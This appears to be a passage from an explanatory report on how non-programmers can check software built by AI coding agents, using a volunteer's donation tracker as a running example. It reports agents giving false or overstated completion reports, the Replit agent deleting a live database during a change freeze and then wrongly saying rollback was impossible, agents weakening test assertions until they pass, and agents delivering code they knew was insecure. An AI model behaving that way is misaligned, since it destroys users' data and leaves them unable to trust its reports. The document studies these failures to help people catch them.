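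A developer is also more likely than a non-programmer to notice a false report. Of the 1,504 episodes whose resolution Tang and colleagues could see, the agent corrected 3% without being asked and 91% only after the developer objected. Their count leaves out false reports that nobody questioned, which are the kind a non-programmer is most likely to accept.

Agents seem to be improving faster at the work than at reporting it. Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers' objections became less frequent overall, but the share that concerned false reports grew. Part of that growth may come from a shift towards command-line agents, where false reports make up a larger share of objections. Tang and colleagues found no statistically significant rise when they analysed command-line tools and code editors separately.

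### Honest mistakes and contradictions

A faithful report can still turn out to be wrong. Suppose the volunteer's agent fixes the comma error in the donation tracker and then tests two amounts, 1,250 and 3,400. If both go in correctly and the agent says so, its report is faithful, even if a colleague later finds that "£1,250" still fails. If the agent says that every amount now works, it claims more than it has checked. If 3,400 went in as 3 and the agent says that both amounts worked, its report contradicts the test result.

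Yang and colleagues found some reports that contradicted the agent's records and others that claimed more than the records supported. The agent that reported 14 items had a list of ten in its records. Another agent ran a tool that looks for problems in code, kept only the line showing that the tool had checked 236 files, and reported "All clean". That line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found an error. Several of the study's categories cover both kinds of claim, so its counts don't show which is more common.

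Even a contradiction doesn't prove that an agent meant to deceive, since the agent may have misread a list or lost track of a result. Yang and colleagues did not test for causes. Tang and colleagues hypothesize that training may reward working code and confident statements of completion more than accurate reporting. They couldn't determine a cause from the conversation in 48% of the false-report episodes they studied.

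### The Replit incident

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent. By the end of day eight, he had complained of unwanted changes and made-up data, according to Tom's Hardware. On day nine, he discovered that the agent had deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. When he asked about it, the agent confirmed the deletion and, as Fortune (2025) reports, said it had panicked when its queries came back empty.

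In posts from 18 July that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent then told him he couldn't restore the data with a rollback (a return to an earlier saved version). He tried one anyway, and he wrote that it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation said a rollback also reversed changes to the database. Lemkin noticed the deletion, but the false report could have led him to give up on data he could still recover.

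It is less clear whether the agent contradicted something it had seen. Lemkin thought it had either invented the answer or not known about the rollback, and the news accounts don't include the records of the agent's work that could settle this. The agent's talk of panic is also weak evidence of what went wrong, because it came only when he asked for an explanation. SFist (2025) reports his allegation that the agent fabricated reports and user data to cover up the deletion. But he had complained about fake data before he discovered the deletion, so the fake data may have been a separate problem.

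In a post quoted by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on 20 July that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He said Replit had begun separating test databases from live ones automatically, and he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Separate databases protect live data better than an instruction to the agent does, because they don't depend on the agent following the instruction or reporting accurately.

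Lemkin is not a clear example of a non-programmer. Fortune calls him a software engineer and tech entrepreneur, while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post, describes him as an investor who had built the application entirely on Replit. He kept using Replit and told Fortune that if it happened again, he would challenge the agent's account instead of relying on it.

### How a test can pass and check almost nothing

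A test checks only what its assertions specify, though it can look like better evidence than a report because a computer runs it. Many tests also replace real components, such as a database or a bank, with stand-ins called mocks. This is often sensible because it prevents side effects such as charging a real card.

This test of the donation tracker uses a mock database:

```python
def save_donation(database, name, text):
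    database.insert(name, int(text.split(",")[0]))   # "1,250" becomes 1

def test_save_donation():
    database = Mock()                                # stand-in database
    save_donation(database, "Ana", "1,250")
    database.insert.assert_called()                  # passes
```

The assertion checks only that the program tried to save something, so the test passes even though the amount is wrong. A stricter assertion would catch the error:

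```python
    database.insert.assert_called_once_with("Ana", 1250)   # fails
```

Even the stricter test can't show that the real database would accept the donation, because this mock accepts anything.

*Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with more serious consequences. A program asks a bank to approve a payment and tries again if the bank doesn't answer in time. In the test, a mock bank fails to answer the first request and approves the second. A correct program then stops, but a faulty one sends a third request. Both programs report that the payment succeeded, so both pass an assertion about the result. Only an assertion that the bank received exactly two requests exposes the fault, which in real use might charge a customer twice.

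In one report that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent repaired a plugin (an add-on for another program) and tested it with a mock in place of part of that program. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that it should start normally, but it froze when the user tried it with the real program. The user noticed the freeze, but an error in a saved amount could pass both the test and a quick look at the screen.

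### Repairing tests until they run

Ning and colleagues measured how well AI systems write these parts of a test. They took 165 sets of tests for open-source programs and removed the mocks, their prepared answers, and the assertions about how the program used them. Six AI models each had one attempt to fill in the gaps. Three agents could also run the tests and revise them. All three agents used DeepSeek-v4-pro, one of the six models, so the fairest comparison is between the agents and that model working alone.

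Running their tests helped the agents fix the ones that didn't work. For programs written in Java, 71% to 89% of the agents' tests passed, compared with 44% of the tests from DeepSeek alone. But a test that passes on a correct program is useful only if it fails when the program is wrong. Ning and colleagues planted faults in how the programs used other components, choosing only faults that the original tests had caught. The table shows how many of these faults the new tests caught, counting only tests that passed on the correct program.

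| Who completed the tests | Java faults caught | Python faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek alone | 69% | 98% |
| Claude Code | 71% | 90% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 64% | 70% |
| OpenCode | 60% | 82% |

The agents' Python tests missed more faults than tests the same model wrote without feedback. There was little difference on Java. Part of the Python gap could be because the agents and the model alone passed different sets of tests, some harder than others.

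One repair shows how an agent can weaken a test. The original test required exactly two requests for a database's version number. Claude Code first wrote an assertion that expected one request, and the test failed. It then changed the assertion to "at least once", which passed but would also have passed with 300 requests. In another case, the agent left out a check that the program never made a certain request. The agents had to write these checks themselves, so they weren't tampering with tests that someone had supplied.

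Ning and colleagues also examined the agents' tests that ran but didn't match the originals. Of these, 67% in Java and 82% in Python had a faulty or missing assertion about how the program used a mock, and more than 44% in each language lacked at least one assertion altogether. The figures don't measure how often an agent removed a check to make a test pass, since it may never have written the check. Giving the agents ten minutes instead of five produced more tests that ran, but did not bring the tests closer to the originals.

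Agents can repair a test without weakening it. *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (2026) studied tests that broke when the program changed. OpenAI's Codex failed to repair some of them on its own, but when the researchers told it which changes mattered, it corrected the set-up and left the assertions alone. A non-programmer usually couldn't supply that information, though another tool might.

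Agents also seem to use mocks more often than people do. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) analysed 1.2 million commits from 2025 in projects set up for coding agents. Among commits that touched tests, 36% of the agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits. Agents touched tests in 23% of all their commits, compared with 13% for other commits. The study counted mocks, not the faults that tests missed, so it can't show that the agents' tests were worse.

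If an agent misunderstands a request, it may make the same mistake in the program and in the test, so even a strict test can be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models repaired software and AI-written tests checked the repairs. Of the first repairs that passed these tests, 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33% of GPT-4o's failed separate held-out tests. Both models are old, and current ones probably do better.

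### When a second AI finds real faults

A separate AI reviewer can catch many unfaithful claims in an agent's report if it has the records of the agent's work. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out each claim in a report and compare it with what the agent did. They also gave the model the same records and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims.

| Result for 2,356 claims | Simple question | FaithDetector |
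|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it caught | 60% | 87% |
| Alarms that were correct | 79% | 91% |
| Claims it did not flag that were unfaithful | 10% | 3% |

These figures imply that about a fifth of all the claims were unfaithful, and that the claims even the simple question didn't flag were about half as likely to be unfaithful as claims overall. But if the volunteer pasted only the agent's report into another chatbot, that chatbot would have no records to compare the report with. A faithful report can also leave things out. If the agent never mentions who can open the donor list, there is no false claim for FaithDetector to find.

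Letting one agent write the tests and another write the program can help too. In *ExecCritic* (2026), a test agent writes tests without seeing the repair agent's work, and the tests stay fixed while the repair agent revises the program. After the researchers trained both agents for these roles, the pair solved 72.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench. The original repair agent, working without tests, solved 11.4 percentage points fewer, though some of the gain may come from the training. Poor tests could make the repairs worse, and both agents could misread a request in the same way. If a charity's financial year starts in April and its volunteer asks only for "this year's total", both agents might count from January.

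Experts have combined AI review with other checks to find faults in much larger programs. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) used randomly generated inputs and AI code audits to look for faults in compilers that an agent had written. Repair agents then fixed every defect the system had detected, but that can't show how many it missed, and specialists had designed the checks.

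Deng and colleagues' audit of 200 live applications is probably the best evidence that AI reviewers can find faults that matter to non-programmers. An agent tried to confirm the reported vulnerabilities, and the researchers agreed with 92% of those that remained. AI reviewers can also miss or dismiss problems, and the one that Parris compared with a fixed-rule scanner may have done so.

Without the confirmation step and the human review, the owners of those applications would have received an average of 11 warnings each, and the researchers confirmed only 56% of them. An owner who can't read code would struggle to tell which warnings were real, and might ask the agent to "fix" protections that already worked. The auditing agents were also looking for security holes. None of these studies had an agent use an application as its owner would, so they don't show whether it would notice, for example,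 that "Total this year" includes last year's donations.

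## What can a non-programmer check beyond running the program?

An AI reviewer can read code that the volunteer can't, but it may not, for example, have a record of which donations came in this year or who is allowed to see the donors' names. The volunteer knows these things and can use them to choose tests that reveal far more about the donation tracker than her five practice donations did.

### Five checks on behaviour

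The simplest check is to try a case whose answer she already knows. Suppose she writes down three entries and works out this year's total on paper before typing anything. The table compares her answer with what the fourth version of the tracker would show.

| Entry | Should add | Adds in the fourth version |
|---|---|---|
| £20, dated last December | £0 | £20 |
| £1,250, typed with the comma | £1,250 | £1 |
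| £40, then corrected to £45 | £45 | £85 |
| **Total this year** | **£1,295** | **£106** |

Three entries expose three of the five silent errors. The arithmetic is easy, but to choose those entries she has to suspect that old dates, commas and corrections might cause trouble. Copying in a whole year from the notebook would take longer, but she would have to guess less, because real records contain awkward cases that practice data leaves out.

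It also helps to work out the expected result before looking at the program's output. *End User Software Engineering*, a survey of research on people who program for their own purposes, cites studies in which users misjudged between 5% and 23% of spreadsheet values. The users were much more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one.

If she imports old records, she can compare totals before and after. A spreadsheet with 312 donations totalling £14,680 should produce the same count and total in the tracker. Errors can cancel out, as they did in the mailing list's row count, so matching totals don't prove that the import is correct. Totals for each donor would have exposed the mailing list's errors, and monthly totals would expose swapped days and months, because a donation from 3 April would move to March. RADAR, the system tested in *Fail Loudly*, automates related checks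 for agents that analyse data.

Sometimes she won't know the right answer. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* points out that results in data science are often statistical and hard to judge from examples. She may still know how the answer should change when the input changes. If she adds £10 from Ana, the total should rise by £10, but with the faulty mailing list it would rise by £20.

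She can also enter something the program should refuse, such as a donation of minus £20 or a date next year. She should try both typing the date and picking it from a calendar, because the program may apply different rules to each. Afterwards she should reload the page to see what the program has stored, which would also catch a program that displays "Donation saved" without saving anything.

To find out who can see the donor list, she can open it in a private browser window, where she isn't logged in, and then from a second account that should have no access. If each thank-you letter has its own web address, she can copy the address of one donor's letter and try to open it while logged in as another donor. These checks test for broken access control, the most common kind of vulnerability reported in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. Deng and colleagues found a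 healthcare provider's live platform that exposed a large amount of customer information because of broken access control.

If the second account can open the list, the tracker has a security hole. If it can't, there may still be one, because an attacker can edit the requests a browser sends, as Palmer did with Linkable. The check can't detect injection either.

When she reports a failure, she should hold back a similar example to test the repair. If she tells the agent that "1,250" goes in as 1, she can try "3,400" afterward. Code that only special-cases 1,250 would still store 3. Once she reports that an example failed, she needs a new one for the next test. She also has to keep the held-back examples out of anything the agent can read, including the tracker's database.

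Researchers have not tested most of this advice on non-programmers working with coding agents. The known-answer check has the best support. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants could expose a billing error by entering a charge and an equal refund, though all of them knew some Python. Business students have tested spreadsheets by judging values and stating permitted ranges, which resembles the checks on known answers and refused inputs. The advice to compare totals after an import, use a second account and withhold fresh examples is based on what is known about the errors, not on trials with users.

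### What You See Is What You Test

These checks don't show the volunteer what to try next or when she has tried enough. In the late 1990s, Gregg Rothermel, Margaret Burnett and colleagues developed a method called "What You See Is What You Test" for spreadsheet users with the same problem. *Software Engineering for End-User Programmers* (Cook, Prabhakararao and colleagues, 2004) describes how it works. Cells with formulas start with a red border. When the user decides that a value is right, she ticks a box in the cell. The border then turns purple if she has tested part of the formula and blue if she has tested all of it.

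The system bases the colours on links between formulas. Each link joins an expression that gives one cell its value to a place where another formula uses that value. The system counts a link as tested once it has helped produce a value that the user ticked, so one tick can also change the colour of cells earlier in the calculation.

*Integrating Automated Test Generation into the WYSIWYT Spreadsheet Testing Methodology* (Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues, 2006) describes a spreadsheet that checks whether an order of pens and paper clips is within an office's budget. The formula for the answer has two branches. When the user ticks the answer as correct, its border turns only partly blue, because the current order has used one branch. The border can turn fully blue only after she tries an order that uses the other branch. If she later edits a formula, the cells that depend on it lose some of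 their blue. In the acceptance loop, nothing shows the volunteer which earlier checks she needs to repeat when she receives a new version.

A "Help Me Test" button searches for inputs that would use untested links. Users can also state the range a value should fall in, and the system calculates the range the formulas could produce. In one example, a user states that a Celsius temperature must be between 0 and 100, but the system calculates a range of 0 to 500. It circles both ranges, which prompts the user to look for a mistake in the formulas.

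The designers also had to interest people who hadn't planned to test anything. Burnett, Fisher and Rothermel call their strategy "Surprise-Explain-Reward" in *A Methodology to Improve Dependability in Spreadsheets*. An unfamiliar checkbox makes the user curious, a short explanation describes what she could gain by using it, and ticking it produces visible progress or helps her find an error.

Cook and colleagues summarise the experiments, nearly all of which used second- and third-year business students. In two controlled experiments, students with the method tested more of the spreadsheet with fewer redundant tests, and made more correct changes to it, than students without it. In another, students who could also state ranges found more bugs, and found them faster, than students who had only the coloured borders. Students who used these tools also judged more realistically whether their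 spreadsheets contained errors. This matters because, according to *End User Software Engineering*, people become significantly more overconfident when a program immediately shows them values without feedback about correctness, as happens in the acceptance loop.

This is some of the best evidence that people without programming training can test more effectively. But Cook and colleagues were summarising their own group's work, and they report statistically significant differences without giving their size. The experiments also used Forms/3, a research spreadsheet. *Scaling a Dataflow Testing Methodology to the Multiparadigm World of Commercial Spreadsheets* (Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues, 2006) extended the method to Excel, but its experiment measured the resources the technique required on existing spreadsheets, not whether people found more errors.

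A blue border can also be wrong, because it depends on the user's judgement. People are more reliable when they reject a value than when they accept one, so the researchers tried to stop many ticks from outweighing a few rejections. This improved the system's feedback.

The method also measures only how well someone has tested the existing formulas. Suppose the volunteer's total were a spreadsheet formula that added up every donation, whatever its year. Five donations from this year and one tick could turn the total's border fully blue, because the formula has no rule about years to test. For the same reason, the colours couldn't show that a login is missing.

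A web application also hides most of the intermediate values that a spreadsheet displays. The volunteer could ask the agent to show, next to the total, a list of the donations included in it, so that one from last year would stand out. Virk and Liu's participants caught a simple flaw more often when the explanation set out each step, although the evidence for this was weak.

### Asking the agent for safer code

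She could also change her request. Deng and colleagues tested several ways of doing this in a replay experiment. They randomly chose 70 vulnerabilities from their audit, covering seven of the eight causes. They left out the eighth, invented technical details, because these are hard to reproduce. For each vulnerability, they restored the project to its state before the vulnerability appeared, asked an agent for the same feature again, and checked by hand whether the same vulnerability or a similar one came back.

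The baseline agent used its default set-up, the middle model of the GPT-5.6 family (Terra), and a short prompt like one a non-expert might write. Seven other configurations each changed one thing from the baseline. The researchers ran all eight configurations three times on each of the 70 vulnerabilities, for a total of 1,680 runs.

| Configuration | Runs in which the hole returned |
|---|---|
| Prompt asks for production-ready code | 11.0% |
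| Added security skill | 11.9% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Baseline | 25.7% |
| Strongest model (Sol) | 26.2% |
| Weakest model (Luna) | 39.5% |
| Prompt gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

A security skill is a set of instructions that the agent can follow when security matters. Adding one takes a little effort, but anyone can ask for code that is "ready for production". This request more than halved the rate at which security holes returned. About two fifths of the drop came from holes caused by unstated security rules, more than from any other cause. These holes returned in 6.1% of runs instead of 24.2%. The request named no specific rule, so the agent evidently could apply many of them but often didn't unless the user implied that they mattered.

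Detailed technical instructions had the opposite effect. After reading the records of the agent's work, Deng and colleagues concluded that it had followed these instructions too literally and used less of its own judgement about security. They advise users not to supply technical details they don't fully understand. A non-programmer who copies an impressive-looking prompt from the internet might get a less secure application.

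Asking the agent to review its changes barely helped, and it made no difference to holes caused by unstated rules. Deng and colleagues still recommend a self-check before publication, with a more specific list covering unfinished tasks, logins and permissions, input handling, and secret keys. That is sensible, but they didn't test this longer list.

Paying for a stronger model isn't a dependable remedy either. Terra did much better than Luna, but Sol did no better than Terra.

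In 90 of the 434 runs in which the security hole returned (20.7%), the agent had recognised the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway. It often added a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of fixing the problem. A non-programmer can read the agent's final message and refuse to publish until the agent has dealt with every warning in it. This would catch none of the other 344 cases and only some of the 90, because a comment inside code she can't read wouldn't help her.

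The results also varied between identical runs. Of the 560 combinations of vulnerability and configuration, 22% gave both secure and insecure outcomes. So a user who gets one secure page can't conclude that the prompt works.

Deng and colleagues checked each run for one particular hole, in a task that an agent had already got wrong, so the 11.0% doesn't mean that 89% of production-ready applications are secure. If an application had ten such tasks and the chances were independent, at least one hole would return 69% of the time with the production-ready prompt, compared with 95% at baseline. Because they counted only whether the hole returned, the experiment also doesn't show whether the safer prompts made the requested features less likely to work.

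### Training agents to look for hidden risks

A user shouldn't have to know the right phrase, and developers could train agents to consider security without it. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) first examined what secure agents do differently by comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with Qwen 3.5 35B, a smaller open model, on features that both had built successfully. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan and test for the hidden security requirement.

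The researchers then trained Qwen to write features with and without guidance about a known weakness, to identify security requirements that a request left unstated, and to write security tests. In one version, they followed this with reinforcement learning that gave a program half a point if it worked but was insecure, and a full point if it also passed the security tests. A user who only runs the program can't see this difference.

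On tasks to build the server side of a web application from scratch, the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 18.5% to 33.9%. Part of the gain came from more programs working. For someone who accepts programs that work, the improvement was smaller, with the insecure share of those programs falling from 45% to 33%.

The training helped much less with adding features to existing projects. Its best version raised the share of secure, working solutions only from 13.3% to 15.3%, and about three quarters of the working solutions were still insecure. But on a subset of SusVibes with types of weakness absent from the training, the share rose from 7.7% to 19.2%, so the model had learned more than how to avoid the weaknesses it was trained on. The training also slightly improved the model's general coding.

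Wang and colleagues trained a fairly small model, so their percentages can't be used to judge the best current agents. Their approach suits non-programmers because they don't have to do anything, but they benefit only if the company behind their agent adopts it.

### When is running the program enough?

Not every program needs all these checks. Running a program is enough when its maker is the only user, will soon discard it, can judge everything it produces, and would lose little if it failed. For example, a teacher might make a page that sorts 27 pupils into nine groups for one afternoon. She can easily see whether each pupil appears once, and if the page breaks, she can make the groups by hand. But if she uses it every week and relies on it to put every pair of pupils together equally often over the year, she can no longer tell from a single run whether it works.

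Many non-programmers probably do make programs of the first kind, since hobbies and personal projects were their most common uses of vibe coding in Fawzy and colleagues' survey. But *End User Software Engineering* notes that code people regard as "throw away" often stays in use for a long time. Users of CoScripter, a tool for automating and sharing routine tasks, also regularly copied scripts that their authors had never intended for reuse.

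The school-trips application is a good example of a program that needs more checking than just running it. After Google AI Studio built it, Mancas and Mancas put it online in about three minutes so that several people could test it at once. The teacher tested its behavior, while her co-author examined the database tables, queries and backup. He also spent about four hours building a version in Microsoft Access for comparison.

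Much of the application worked well. It blocked attempts to store the same pupil twice, and when a teacher enrolled pupils in a class, it offered only those who were old enough and not already in a class that year. The table lists some of its errors, along with checks that would reveal them.

| Mistake | A check that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Headings in the trip totals are one column too far to the left | Look at the page |
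| "Debtors" includes pupils who have paid | Enter one pupil who has paid and one who hasn't |
| A pupil's age doesn't change when someone corrects the birth date | Correct a date and work out the new age |
| The calendar refuses birth dates before 2013, but the application accepts them when typed | Type a date that it should refuse |
| The same class can make the same trip twice in one day | Enter a trip twice |
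| A 2025 class can go on a trip in 2030 | Enter a trip in the wrong year |

None of these checks requires programming. Anyone who opens the page can see the first mistake, but the last two checks require the teacher to think of rules she had never written down. The case shows that a non-programmer can get a useful application, but it does not show that she would have found these mistakes without her co-author.

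The application came with invented demonstration data, so these mistakes harmed nobody. In real use, it would hold children's names, birth dates and payment records. A teacher who used only the names on the "Debtors" list could ask families for money they had already paid. The description didn't include a login requirement, and Mancas and Mancas report no test of who could open the records, which somebody would also need to check before any school used the application.

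Non-programmers can catch some errors in programs that handle money or inform decisions by testing them against known answers and comparing totals. A small error can repeat with every payment before anyone notices, and people may act on a wrong number long before they learn it was wrong, as with a calculator that understates the clearance a falling worker needs. These checks are no substitute for a security review of logins and access rules. When a program holds other people's data, the people it could harm aren't the ones who decide whether it works. Deng and colleagues advise users to treat AI-generated applications as prototypes and not to expose them casually to real users.

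The volunteer's tracker holds other people's data and records money, so entering five donations successfully was not enough of a test. If she can't find anyone to review the tracker, she can limit the harm from a fault by keeping the notebook up to date as a separate record, running the tracker only on her own laptop, and replacing the donors' names with numbers. A fault would then probably mean an evening of copying, but her three colleagues could no longer enter donations themselves, and letting them do so was one of the reasons she wanted the tracker.
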